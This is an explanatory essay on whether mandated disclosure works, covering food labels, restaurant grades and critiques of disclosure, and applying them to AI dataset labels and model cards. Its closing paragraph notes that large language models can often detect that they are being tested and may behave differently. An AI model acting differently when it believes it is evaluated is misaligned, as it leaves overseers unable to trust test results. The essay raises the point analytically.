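# The limits of mandated disclosure and the case for AI nutrition labels

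## When does compulsory disclosure work, and did it work for food?

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give information to another party or to the public. Publicly traded companies must publish their accounts, factories must report the toxic chemicals they release, and food makers must print nutrients on the packet. Some researchers and lawmakers now want something similar for artificial intelligence, and many of them take the food label as their model. They picture an AI nutrition label as a short, standard summary of a dataset's or model's contents, qualities and limits. Voluntary versions exist, and California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act already require developers to publish some facts about their training data. The analogy depends on food labels having worked. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether they did, and it is mixed.

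### The food label and the dataset label

Congress created the US Nutrition Facts panel in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which took effect in 1994. According to Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007), food makers had to list the calories, total and saturated fat, cholesterol, sodium, carbohydrates, sugars, fibre and protein in each serving, next to the recommended daily amounts. Makers had to use standard serving sizes so that a shopper could compare two tins of soup. The law was meant to reduce chronic illnesses such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, which were killing more than 1.5 million Americans a year. Its supporters hoped that shoppers would eat better and that makers would find it profitable to sell healthier food.

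Holland, Hosny and colleagues, in *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), applied the idea of a nutrition label to the data that developers use to train AI systems. Their prototype had seven modules. The only compulsory one gave basic facts about the file. The others covered the data's origin, the meaning of each variable, summary statistics, plots of pairs of variables, a probabilistic model of the data, and correlations with outside sources such as a census. They designed the label for "data specialists", who choose and clean data before anyone builds a model, but thought a version for the public was possible.

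The designers made a second version after practitioners told them that one fixed label could not serve everyone who might use a dataset. In *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022), Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues describe a web page with three panes, which they had planned to release in late 2020. The first pane gives an overview. In the second, the reader picks an intended use and sees alerts for that use, coloured to show whether a remedy is known. The third holds a longer written account of how the data came about and who manages it. The team built its examples on open datasets because whoever makes the label needs access to the data. They had not solved the problem of labelling proprietary datasets.

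A model card is the equivalent document for a finished model. It is published with the model and states its intended uses, test results and known limits.

The food label is compulsory, uses the same format on every product and is written for shoppers, while the dataset label is voluntary, varies with the reader's purpose and is written for professionals. Evidence about the food label applies to the dataset label only to the extent that both work by the same mechanism.

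### The action cycle

In *Full Disclosure*, the political scientist Fung, the lawyer Graham and the economist Weil try to describe that mechanism by comparing eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen of them American. They study what they call targeted transparency, which is mandated disclosure of specific facts, in a standard format, to achieve a stated policy aim. This excludes freedom-of-information laws, which are meant to promote openness in general.

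Fung and colleagues argue that such a policy works, when it works, through a chain they call the action cycle:

1. The law compels a discloser, such as a food company, to publish certain facts.
2. Users, the people or bodies meant to act on the facts, notice them, understand them and weigh them.
3. Some users change what they do. They buy another brand, sell their shares or organise a protest.
4. The discloser notices the change and works out what caused it.
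5. The discloser alters its product or practice, and the next round of disclosure reflects the alteration.

The chain can fail at any step. For example, a cereal maker may blame a sugary brand's falling sales on a rival's advertising when the cause is shoppers reading the label. The steps can also happen in a different order, since managers who expect a bad reaction sometimes change the product before any customer reacts.

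In the book's terms, a policy has effects when users change their behaviour because of the facts disclosed, but it is effective only when disclosers' responses significantly advance the policy's aim. In its example, shoppers who read cookie labels might switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, or choose leaner cookies but eat more of them. Either way, the label would have changed their behaviour without reducing heart disease.

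Most of the book's explanatory weight rests on steps 2 and 3. People decide by habit and rules of thumb, and they will not do research for every purchase. Facts matter only once they become embedded, meaning part of how people routinely decide. Fung and colleagues give three tests for this:

- **Value.** The facts must help users get something they already want, and users must have a real choice to make. Warnings about workplace chemicals do little for a worker who can neither change jobs nor persuade the manager to change chemicals.
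- **Compatibility with routine.** The facts must turn up in a usable format, at the time and place of the decision. A fuel-economy sticker on a new car does this. A government database of factory emissions does not, because people choosing a house never open it.
- **Comprehensibility.** Users must be able to relate the facts to their decision. In one study, workers grasped only about 60 percent of what chemical safety sheets contained.

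Disclosers face the same three tests. They respond if users' reactions affect their goals, fit how their managers make decisions, and make sense to them. Where ordinary users fail a test, an intermediary can use the information in their place. For example, few mortgage applicants consult lending statistics, but community groups and bank regulators use them to press banks over racial discrimination.

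The authors tested the scheme on eight US policies that other researchers had already evaluated, and rated three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective.

| Policy | Embedded in users' decisions | Embedded in disclosers' decisions | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate financial reports | High | High | Highly effective |
| Los Angeles restaurant hygiene grades | High | High | Highly effective |
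| Mortgage lending data | Moderate to high, through intermediaries | Low day to day, high during mergers | Highly effective |
| Nutrition labels | High for some, low for others | Moderate | Moderately effective |
| Toxic release reports | Low | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Workplace chemical hazards | Low for workers, moderate for firms choosing suppliers | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
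| Patient safety reports (New York, Pennsylvania) | Low | Low to moderate | Ineffective |
| Notice of plant closures | Low | Low | Ineffective |

The table's columns agree well, but the same authors scored all of them, so the agreement supports their theory less than an independent test would. Toxic releases fit the pattern less easily. Hardly any home buyers or investors used the reports, yet executives of some large companies promised cuts of up to 90 percent as soon as reporting became compulsory, and reported releases fell by nearly half in little more than a decade. Some of that fall was only on paper, because companies could change how they estimated their emissions. The rest suggests that disclosure can work even if almost no one in the public reads it, provided that managers dislike what they have to count or regulators use the figures.

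### The food label in the cycle

The panel does best on compatibility, because it is on the packet that shoppers hold as they choose. It does less well on value, because many people choose food by price and taste. It does worse on comprehension. Although the layout is simple, the vocabulary is difficult, and readers need some knowledge of nutrition to use a figure such as grams of saturated fat when choosing food. Fung and colleagues report that well-educated and health-minded shoppers understood the label and changed what they bought, while older and poorer shoppers mostly did not. Dieters tended to watch fat and overlook calories, then gave up on labels when they failed to lose weight.

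Food companies had trouble judging how consumers responded to the labels, because a typical company sells many products and struggles to tell a drop in sales caused by labels from any other drop. Most kept their fatty, salty and sugary products and added low-fat or low-sodium versions. This widened choice but removed few products from sale.

When the book appeared, there was little evidence that the label had improved health. Americans ate less fat in the early 1990s but no fewer calories, and over the longer run they consumed more fat, sugar and calories. One study linked the label to lower body weight and less obesity among non-Hispanic white women, and another found a slight improvement in diets. The "moderately effective" rating concerns changes in behaviour, and some behaviour had changed, even if the rating looks generous given the results on health.

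Part of the weakness came from the statute. Congress exempted fast food, full-service restaurants, fresh meat and seafood, delicatessen items and dietary supplements, which together made up nearly half of what consumers spent on food. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act extended disclosure to restaurants by requiring calorie counts on menus. The nutrition panel also did not have to list trans fats for its first twelve years. By the book's account, scientists had known since the 1970s that these were the most dangerous fats, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require makers to list them until 2006.

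### What later studies found

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) pooled 60 intervention studies from 11 countries, with about two million observations, and separated changes in diet from changes in recipes. Labels cut people's intake of calories by 6.6 percent and of total fat by 10.6 percent, and raised vegetable consumption by 13.5 percent, though the vegetable figure is based on only five results. Manufacturers reduced sodium in their products by 8.9 percent and artificial trans fat by 64.3 percent.

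The trans-fat figure rests on three results and has a wide margin of error, from 37.5 to 91.1 percent, but even the low end exceeds any effect the study found among shoppers. Labels changed little else in the recipes. Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018), the university's account of the study, lists calories, saturated fat and fibre among the things that did not change significantly, though few studies had looked. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior author, pointed out that sodium and trans fat are both additives, and suggested that makers can alter an additive more easily than something naturally present in the food.

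These numbers do not show whether the Nutrition Facts panel works. The meta-analysis combines package labels with restaurant menus and supermarket shelf signs. Many of the studies were not randomised, the restaurant studies often followed people for only one meal, and too few studies measured obesity or other health risks to support any conclusion about health.

Shangguan and colleagues also found no significant difference between types of label. Their literature search ended in 2014, before the boldest labels appeared, which may be why newer work has reached a different result. In 2016 Chile began to require a black octagon on the front of any packaged food high in sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* covers 134 studies in a network meta-analysis, a method that ranks several treatments against each other even where few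 trials compare them directly. It found that nutrient warnings like Chile's multiplied the odds of a healthier choice by 3.61, compared with 1.5 for traffic-light colours. This is roughly what the comprehensibility test predicts, since shoppers can understand an octagon without doing arithmetic. It also means that the regulator, rather than the shopper, judges how much sugar is too much.

Chile provides the best evidence of how both manufacturers and shoppers respond to mandated disclosure. *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change* (Sehgal, Ng and colleagues, 2026) matched the drinks bought by a panel of more than 2,800 urban households with the sugar content printed on each product at the time. Sugar from drinks fell from 17.1 grams per person per day before Chile's labeling law to 13.2 in the law's first phase and 11.2 in its second, a total drop of about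 35 percent. Manufacturers and shoppers contributed about equally at first. Of the 3.9-gram drop in the first phase, 1.1 grams came from new recipes for existing drinks and 1.2 from people buying less. Shoppers accounted for most of the 2.0-gram drop in the second phase, mainly by switching drinks, and new recipes accounted for only 0.3 grams.

The study compares purchases before and after the law with no untreated group, and the same law restricted marketing to children and banned the sale of these products in schools, so these data can't show how much the octagon did alone. The effect on whole diets was also smaller than the effect on drinks. An early evaluation of the first phase, used in *Estimating the dietary and health impact of implementing front-of-pack nutrition labeling* for a Canadian forecast, found that households bought 10.2 percent less sugar but only 3.5 percent fewer calories.

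### Accuracy, enforcement and sesame

All of this assumes that the label is accurate. Fung and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if someone checks the reports and penalises false ones, and they reject some advocates' view of it as regulation without inspectors. The FDA has strong powers on paper, since it can declare an inaccurately labelled product misbranded and remove it from sale. But the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argues that food law is far too weak, that its agencies have shrunk and lack resources, and that food producers have too much influence over them, as summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015). Even an honest label can be imprecise. US rules allow an error of about 20 percent in sugar content, so a serving marked 10 grams might contain 12. Sehgal and colleagues therefore ignored changes in sugar of up to 20 percent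 either way.

Stricter enforcement would not have helped with sesame, where makers obeyed the rule and defeated its purpose. The FASTER Act made sesame the ninth major allergen that US labels must declare, from 1 January 2023. A bakery that used sesame in some products now had to keep traces of it out of the others through careful cleaning and separation. It could not print "sesame" on everything as a precaution, because naming an allergen that is not an ingredient has always been illegal, according to the charity FARE (Food Allergy Research & Education). Some makers complied by adding sesame to bread and buns that had never contained it, and declaring it. They said this was simpler and less expensive than avoiding cross-contact, according to a later revision of Allergy & Asthma Network's *Sesame Allergy and Food Labels* (2021). The American Bakers Association instead cited "consumer safety",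 according to Allergic Living's *FDA Criticized for Response to Bakers Adding Sesame Allergen* (2023).

The labels were accurate, but the 1.6 million Americans with a sesame allergy had fewer things they could eat. A consumer group, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, petitioned the FDA to stop manufacturers from adding sesame. The group's *FDA misses opportunity to prevent food manufacturers from adding sesame* reports that the agency declined, while conceding that it "does not support" the result. The FDA later added a chapter on allergens to its guidance for food plants. The action cycle allows for a policy that has effects but is not effective, though the book covers this route to that outcome in less detail. The bakers were reacting to the cost of compliance, and shoppers' choices played little part.

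### Winston's objections

In *The Efficacy of Information Policy* (2008), the economist Clifford Winston reviewed the evidence behind the book's eight ratings and found no persuasive proof that any of the policies had worked. He argues that the book offers only anecdotes, such as the collapse of Enron, as evidence of a systematic problem for disclosure to solve. He also disputes the successes it reports. Several studies found that average stock returns barely changed after the financial disclosure law of 1933. The lending data left out applicants' credit histories, so they could not clearly show discrimination. The racial gap in home ownership shrank by only two percentage points between 1989 and 1998, which falling interest rates might explain. The fall in food poisoning in Los Angeles coincided with a national decline.

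Winston prefers advertising to compulsory labels as a way to inform people about food. Until the mid-1980s, US rules kept makers from promoting the health content of their products. After that restriction was lifted, people ate more fibre cereal and less fat, without a compulsory label. If many shoppers misread the nutrition panel, as *Full Disclosure* itself reports, they may have learned more from advertisements.

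The disagreement is partly about which test to use. Fung and colleagues ask whether behaviour moved towards the policy's aim, while Winston asks whether consumers ended up better off, after all costs, than they would have been without the policy. Winston's test is harder to meet and better for deciding whether to pass a law, but very few policies of any kind have evidence that would meet it. The advertising argument is also incomplete, because makers of bran cereal will advertise fibre but nobody advertises trans fat. Mandates are meant for facts that sellers would rather leave out, and the later meta-analysis found its largest effect for trans fat. Winston's doubt about counterfactuals has held up better, and it applies fully to the Chilean results. He does allow that a mandate might help when most firms in an industry would like to publish something but each holds back because raising the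 subject alone would damage the whole trade.

### When disclosure is the wrong tool

The book's authors later marked out limits of their own. Weil, Graham and Fung, in *Targeting Transparency* (2013), a short article in *Science*, name three conditions under which a government should look for another instrument even though the public lacks information it needs:

- No agreed metric exists for the thing in question.
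- Nobody can communicate the risk clearly.
- The responsible agency lacks the capacity to design the disclosure or oversee it.

The first condition mostly doesn't apply to food, because a gram of fat is the same in any product, but the other two sometimes do. The colour-coded terrorism alerts introduced in the US in 2002 are a clearer example of the second. The government rated the danger on a five-colour scale without explaining what it was or what anyone should do about it, and people learned to ignore the alerts.

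Weil and colleagues add that requiring specific safety practices may work better than disclosure when the government already knows which practices it wants. They would ban a substance, such as mercury in food, when people's varied responses to a label would leave some of them exposed to an unacceptable hazard.

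## Do people read and use what they are told?

Fung and colleagues believe that disclosure can work if its designers fit it to people's habits, but the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider believe that it mostly cannot. They open *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) by describing mandated disclosure as perhaps the most common and "least successful" regulatory technique in American law, and they conclude that lawmakers should give it up.

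Their target is disclosure meant to help a layperson make a careful decision about something unfamiliar, such as a mortgage, a medical treatment or the use of personal data. It succeeds only if every link in a chain holds:

1. Lawmakers choose the facts that matter to the decision.
2. Disclosers understand what the law wants and convey it accurately.
3. People read what they receive.
4. They understand it.
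5. They use it to decide.

The argument is strong largely because the chain has so many links. If each of the five links held 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 17 percent of the time. The links are not independent in practice, since people who read a form are probably also better at understanding it, but a policy can still do fairly well at every step and fail overall.

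### Where the chain breaks

Disclosure can fail before anyone reads it, because the information may be inaccurate. US employers must keep safety sheets for the hazardous chemicals they use, and Fung and colleagues cite research that found only 51 percent of the sheets were at least partially accurate in every section.

For disclosure to work, people have to read it. *TMI?* (Bubb 2015), a long review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, repeats the book's story about Richard Posner, a federal judge and prominent legal scholar, who said of the disclosures for a home loan, "I didn't read, I just signed." Posner could presumably have understood them, but many people lack the literacy or numeracy to do so. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that disclosure improves understanding in some studies, but they think people still understand far too little to make a good decision.

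Even people who understand a disclosure may not want to make the decision. In one study the book cites, half of the patients wanted their doctor to choose the treatment. Employees typically spend less than an hour designing their retirement portfolio, and many put off joining the plan for years, even though they lose their employer's contributions by waiting. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this decision aversion and consider it sensible, because someone who studied every disclosure would have little time for anything else.

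Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish two ways disclosure exhausts attention: overload, when a single disclosure is too long or complex, and accumulation, when there are too many disclosures, even if each one is good. Their mortgage example involves both. They count 49 disclosure documents at a typical closing, the meeting where a home buyer signs for the loan. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new US regulator, redesigned one of them, and the new form did well in laboratory tests. Ben-Shahar and Schneider praise the form in The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, their own summary of the book. But borrowers receive it in a stack that can exceed a hundred pages. Other statutes require the remaining documents, on matters such as insurance, tax and fraud, and no single agency can shorten the stack. Ben-Shahar compares attention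 to an overgrazed common, because each new mandate uses up a little of it and weakens all the others. Lawmakers ignore this effect because they are thinking about one problem at a time.

The example makes it very unlikely that borrowers read everything. It is weaker evidence that the Bureau's form failed, since a borrower could read the one good form and ignore the others.

### Why not simplify?

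Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that shortening a disclosure, or reducing it to a single score, doesn't make a complicated decision simple. Their example is the annual percentage rate, which expresses the yearly cost of a loan as one number. It helps a borrower compare several thirty-year loans at fixed rates, but not choose between a long loan with low monthly payments and a shorter one with a lower rate, or decide whether a cheaper loan is worth a penalty for early repayment. With an adjustable-rate loan, nobody knows what the later payments will be.

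They also doubt that simplified disclosures stay simple. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968 and an act to simplify it in 1980, but after the 2008 crisis reformers made much the same complaints about the same disclosures. Lawmakers add something to the form after every new scandal, because disclosure looks harmless and nearly free. It appeals to people who want to protect free choice, and companies prefer it to stricter rules, so legislatures sometimes pass mandates unanimously.

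The authors offer no general replacement for mandated disclosure. They say doctors were right to give up bloodletting even when they had no cure to replace it. Elsewhere they allow that disclosure sometimes helps, and ask only for a presumption against it. They want lawmakers to work out which problems need a response, and then what kind would help. For advice on complex choices, they would rely on intermediaries, who they think do better than mandated disclosures and don't need mandates to do their work. The claim that intermediaries don't need mandates is doubtful, because the community groups that pressed US banks over racial discrimination used lending data that the law required the banks to publish.

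### The test of the restaurant grades

Restaurant grades in Los Angeles look like the best counterexample. In January 1998 the county began condensing about a hundred inspection criteria into an A, B or C displayed at the restaurant's entrance. A diner can take in the grade at a glance and, if it is bad, eat somewhere else. In a 2003 study, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent, that an A grade raised a restaurant's revenue by more than 5 percent, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent. Fung and colleagues relied on this study when they rated the grades highly effective. Nearly 30 other jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since introduced grades.

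Some of those schemes worked poorly. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so diners learned very little from the grade. In New York, a good score did not predict a clean kitchen later, and food-borne illness did not discernibly fall after grading began in 2010. Settling disputes over grades also took inspectors' time there away from more serious hazards. Ben-Shahar and Schneider took such results to show that accurate summary grades are hard to produce. Bubb thought the results showed that the two cities had designed their inspections badly, and asked what Los Angeles had done better.

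Restaurant grades in Los Angeles now seem unlikely to have reduced illness either. While planning a randomised trial of grades around Seattle, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, 2019) noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that a trial would struggle to detect even a 20 percent fall. They then went back to the Californian records, extended them from 5 years to 26, and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report.

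Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. But one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history struck Southern California just before that period. Most of it appeared to come from contaminated eggs at a single large ranch, and northern counties saw no overall increase. As the outbreak faded and egg producers tightened their safety rules, illness fell across Southern California, whether or not a county graded its restaurants. Orange County did not, yet its salmonella rate fell by 41 percent in 1998, while the rate in Los Angeles fell by 20 percent.

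Ho and colleagues then ran the original statistical model as if the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated benefit of these imaginary grades was about the same as that of the real ones. They also found that the model wrongly assumed that food-borne illness and other digestive illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. With Southern California as the comparison, correcting this error changes the estimated effect on admissions from a drop of about 24 percent to a rise of 2 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

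Jin and Leslie defended their result in a reply, also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They wrote that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, though not significantly relative to the rest of the south, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered, in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, that adding just two earlier years of data leaves no evidence of an effect. The outbreak is a better explanation than spillover, which does not readily explain why Orange County improved more than Los Angeles or why illness began to fall years before the grades existed.

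The findings on revenue and inspection scores still stand, because Ho and colleagues did not retest them. However, the Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil founded, notes some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient over time, which may explain some of the rise in scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study researchers conducted with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, also found an effect on diners. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to the others, and a prominent alert cut them by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

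The Los Angeles evidence therefore conflicts with both books. The policy no longer deserves the rating "highly effective", because there is no good evidence that it reduced illness. But diners seem to have noticed, understood and acted on a simple grade, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect people to fail at those steps. The case for making posting compulsory was never strong, since the 2003 study found no significant difference between compulsory and voluntary posting.

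### What the critics say

One critic in The Regulatory Review complains that the book leaves out disclosures that seem to work, including fuel-economy figures, greenhouse gas reports, company accounts and tax returns. Tax returns show how much a disclosure's usefulness depends on who reads it. A tax office has staff to read returns and the power to punish false ones, while a borrower at a mortgage closing has neither.

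Bubb describes a better-documented success. Before nutrition labels became compulsory in the US, makers of salad dressing usually labelled only the low-fat kinds. Once every bottle had a label, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly. Shoppers had apparently not assumed that unlabelled dressings were high in fat, so compulsory labels gave them information they hadn't got from voluntary labelling.

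Bubb also argues that a disclosure can influence people without informing them. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, the average number of calories per purchase fell by 6 percent. Customers' knowledge of the counts did not measurably improve, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when explaining their choices. The posted numbers may have worked simply as a reminder. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's points about comprehension carry little weight against a disclosure that works this way. But the regulator has to know which choices people should make, and when the regulator does know, Bubb, like Weil and colleagues, would often prefer a standard or a ban.

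Other critics accept the evidence that disclosure fails but disagree about why. Another contributor to The Regulatory Review calls failed disclosure a symptom of weak regulation. People dislike choosing among 30 prescription drug plans because the choice is hard, and it would be just as hard without the paperwork. The essay's main example is the "yo-yo" car sale, in which a buyer drives home before the credit is final and the dealer later demands a costlier loan or cancels the deal. A clearer form would not stop this practice, and the critic wants the law to forbid it. Radin (2014), in *Less Than I Wanted To Know*, asks why the book attacks only mandated disclosure. Firms also write fine print that no law requires, and they profit when people don't read or understand it. Many mandates began as a response to that fine print.

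These objections weaken the book's remedy more than its evidence. Repealing a useless warning would save customers some attention, but the contract term it warned about would still bind them.

### Effects on disclosers

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's chain ends with the recipient's decision, so it leaves out how disclosers respond to having to publish. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, reviewed the research and concluded that disclosure often changes disclosers' behavior even when it hardly affects recipients. They call this the "telltale heart effect", after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart. Early promises by US companies to cut toxic releases fit this pattern.

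Their other examples are mixed. One study compared menus at five fast-food chains that had restaurants in places with calorie-labelling laws and four chains that did not. The chains subject to the laws added more healthy main dishes between 2005 and 2011, but the change in average calories per main dish did not differ between the two groups. The evidence on household appliances is stronger. Energy labels had a fairly weak effect on shoppers, but so many European products reached the top grade, A, that regulators had to add A+ and A++.

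Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that companies overestimate how many customers are paying attention. If so, the effect may fade as companies learn the truth.

Disclosure can also make disclosers behave worse. In laboratory experiments, some advisers stood to gain if the people they advised made a wrong estimate. When these advisers had to reveal their conflict of interest, they gained more and the people they advised did worse. Advisers probably feel less responsible for giving honest advice once they have given a warning, an effect called moral licensing. This finding applies most directly to conflicts of interest, but a developer who has published a product's faults might also feel less pressure to fix them.

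### Expert readers and AI assistants

Dataset labels are mainly for professionals, which weakens some of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections. Poor numeracy and decision aversion matter less because data specialists can read statistical tables and choose data as part of their job. Accumulation is still a problem, since someone comparing forty datasets has forty labels to read. Expertise also doesn't make up for a label that is inaccurate or lists the wrong facts.

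Evidence from other fields suggests that experts use disclosures selectively. Chemical safety sheets served workers poorly, but companies that bought chemicals found them so useful that some manufacturers began to supply them for non-hazardous products. In an early survey that Fung and colleagues cite, 30 percent of employers had switched to safer chemicals. But in a survey of Pennsylvania cardiologists, 87 percent said the state's reports on deaths after heart surgery had little or no influence on where they referred patients. They thought the reports focused too narrowly on deaths, adjusted poorly for how ill the patients had been, and used unreliable data. Finding these faults took some expertise, so the obstacle was not a lack of understanding. Expert readers can also lack a reason to act on what they read. Loewenstein and colleagues mention an argument that extensive disclosures before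 2008 failed to deter even sophisticated investors from the transactions that led to the financial crisis.

AI assistants could give ordinary people some of the help an expert reader would. An assistant could read all 49 mortgage documents and point out the early-repayment penalty, which should ease both overload and accumulation. The studies above all concern human readers, so this is a prediction. The assistant would have to be accurate and work in the borrower's interest. The borrower would still have to want the summary, weigh a lower payment against a longer loan, and have another lender to turn to. Firms might also write longer terms if they expected software to read them.

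If assistants worked well, they would weaken the case for abolishing mandates. Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to mandates largely because reading disclosures uses up people's attention, and software could save much of it. Mandates would also still be useful, because an assistant can only summarise what a firm has published, and firms tend to leave out unflattering facts unless the law requires them.

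## Does seeing inside an AI system make its makers accountable?

An AI assistant that reads every disclosure still depends on the right facts being disclosed. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) raises the harder problem that even a tireless expert with full access to an AI system's code and data might fail to understand the system, or might understand it but be unable to hold its makers accountable for what it does.

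They criticize the reasoning behind many calls for openness, which holds that observing a system produces facts, that enough facts add up to knowledge of how it works, and that whoever has that knowledge can judge the system and change it. They trace the idea to the Enlightenment and quote the philosopher Jeremy Bentham: "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". They list nutrition labels among its twentieth-century results. Its history also includes New York's eighteenth-century "lantern laws", which gave others control over enslaved Black, mixed-race and Indigenous people by keeping them visible, requiring them to carry lamps after dark unless a white person was with them.

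### Ten limits

Most of the ten limits in the article apply to any institution, and some are close to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaints. The case for openness assumes that individuals have time to find information, the skill to interpret it, equally good information about the alternatives, and somewhere to debate what they have learned. Ananny and Crawford call this a neoliberal view of people because it moves the work of oversight from governments to individuals. Openness can also hide things, as when an organisation that must hand over its records prints all of them, in hundreds of reams, so that nobody finds the incriminating page. This overload is deliberate, whereas the overload Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe mostly results from well-meant mandates.

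Openness can also do harm. Secrecy protected the people who ran the Underground Railroad, which helped enslaved Americans escape. Companies similarly argue that publishing details would expose trade secrets or help people cheat the system. But there are options between secrecy and full publication. WikiLeaks released a whole database of Afghan war logs, with some redactions that its media partners demanded, while Edward Snowden gave files on US and British surveillance to journalists and let them decide what the public needed to see.

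Openness does not reliably build trust either. According to the article, there is little solid research showing that it does, and people's confidence depends on what they learn and when. Professionals also protect their expertise by controlling which parts of their work outsiders see, and special interests can use open data for their own ends. Tobacco companies, for example, used public information to keep producing alternative explanations for the effects of smoking.

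The remaining four limits, which concern power, understanding, technical complexity and time, matter most for AI labels.

Publicity only hurts those who have something to lose from it. Data brokers, the firms that collect and resell personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness, partly because information in their market often cannot be traced to its source. If bad conduct continues after everyone knows about it, the public may become more cynical. The action cycle also stops when disclosers have no reason to respond. A developer can publish an embarrassing label and carry on, unless customers can leave or a regulator can impose a penalty.

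Seeing a system is also different from understanding it. The article's examples come from education. Friedrich Froebel, who founded the kindergarten, gave children objects to combine so they could learn how simple parts make complex patterns. Later designers of construction kits deliberately hid some mechanisms and let children alter others. By this reasoning, an auditor who can run a model on inputs they choose may learn more than one who reads a long description of it.

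Disclosure has a technical limit because even a system's makers may be unable to explain it. When Google's photo app tagged Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the design could not say exactly where the problem lay. A program might also briefly compute a variable that corresponds to race and then discard it, leaving no record for a freedom-of-information request to obtain. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) describes similar trouble explaining Pensim2, a British government model of pensions far simpler than today's AI. One of its developers knew how the spreadsheets applied the model's parameters but had "no idea" how they were derived.

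This limit is less absolute than in 2018. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now uses tools to read some of a model's internal activity, although they fall well short of a full explanation.

Time is the easiest of the four to deal with. Code, training data and test data together show a system only at one moment, and it may soon change. Anthropic published its report on Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and by 11 November outside researchers were testing Fable 5.2. A developer can issue a new label with each version, as a food maker does with a new recipe. That works less well if a system keeps learning from its users or its developer adjusts its settings between versions.

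### Looking across the system

Ananny and Crawford propose looking "across" a system instead of inside it. They treat an AI system as an assemblage of people, institutions, code, data and machines that together produce its effects. An observer who knows one part cannot tell from it what the whole will do.

Anthropic's technical report *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to it. Safety instructions on Anthropic's own chat site also improved how the model handled harmful requests. A label describing only the weights would leave out all of these differences.

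The article turns the limits it describes into questions for people who design accountability systems. If exposure does not shame a company, where does the company's power come from? If publication could hurt people, who bears the risk? If insiders cannot explain a system, do they understand it well enough to use it in a particular setting? Does it need more development, or should anyone build it at all?

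These are good questions to ask before drafting a disclosure rule because they make the drafter decide what the disclosure is for, but they give a regulator little help beyond that. The article names no agency, measure, threshold or penalty, and it supports the limits it describes with examples rather than a test of whether looking across a system works better than looking inside it. The question about whether insiders understand a system comes closest to a policy, since it suggests requiring approval before release, but someone would still have to decide how much understanding is enough.

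The article also gives little attention to the simpler option of publishing outcomes, as US mortgage lenders must. Outcome figures can mislead too when they leave out facts that might explain them, which was Winston's objection to the lending data.

### A balanced dataset and an unequal model

An accurate description of one part of an AI system can mislead. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict who will repay a loan, using 10,000 past loans, half to people in group A and half to people in group B. A dataset label accurately reports the even split. Because lending conditions have changed, the developer counts each recent record four times as much as an older one. If 80 percent of group A's records are recent but only 20 percent of group B's are, group A's records carry 17,000 units of weight and group B's carry 8,000, so group A makes up 68 percent of the weighted data. The model will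 probably learn group A's patterns better and reject more people in group B who would have repaid.

A dataset with 8,000 records from group A and 2,000 from group B looks skewed, but a developer can give the groups equal weight by counting each of group B's records four times. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use such re-weighting to argue that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. They note that dataset documentation may cover re-weighting done while preparing the data, but that when they wrote, no disclosure requirement covered re-weighting done through the design of the training algorithm.

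Re-weighting also has limits. Counting 2,000 people four times adds no new people, and no weighting can help a group that is missing from the data. The dataset label is therefore still useful as a warning. But finding out whether the finished model treats the groups equally requires testing it and comparing its errors for each group. Model cards can report these results.

### When a model recognises a test

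A biscuit contains the same amount of sugar in a laboratory as in a kitchen. Likewise, the loan model receives the same columns of numbers whether or not anyone is testing it. But large language models, which produce text and increasingly carry out tasks on computers, can often detect from the wording or set-up that they are being tested, and they may then behave differently.

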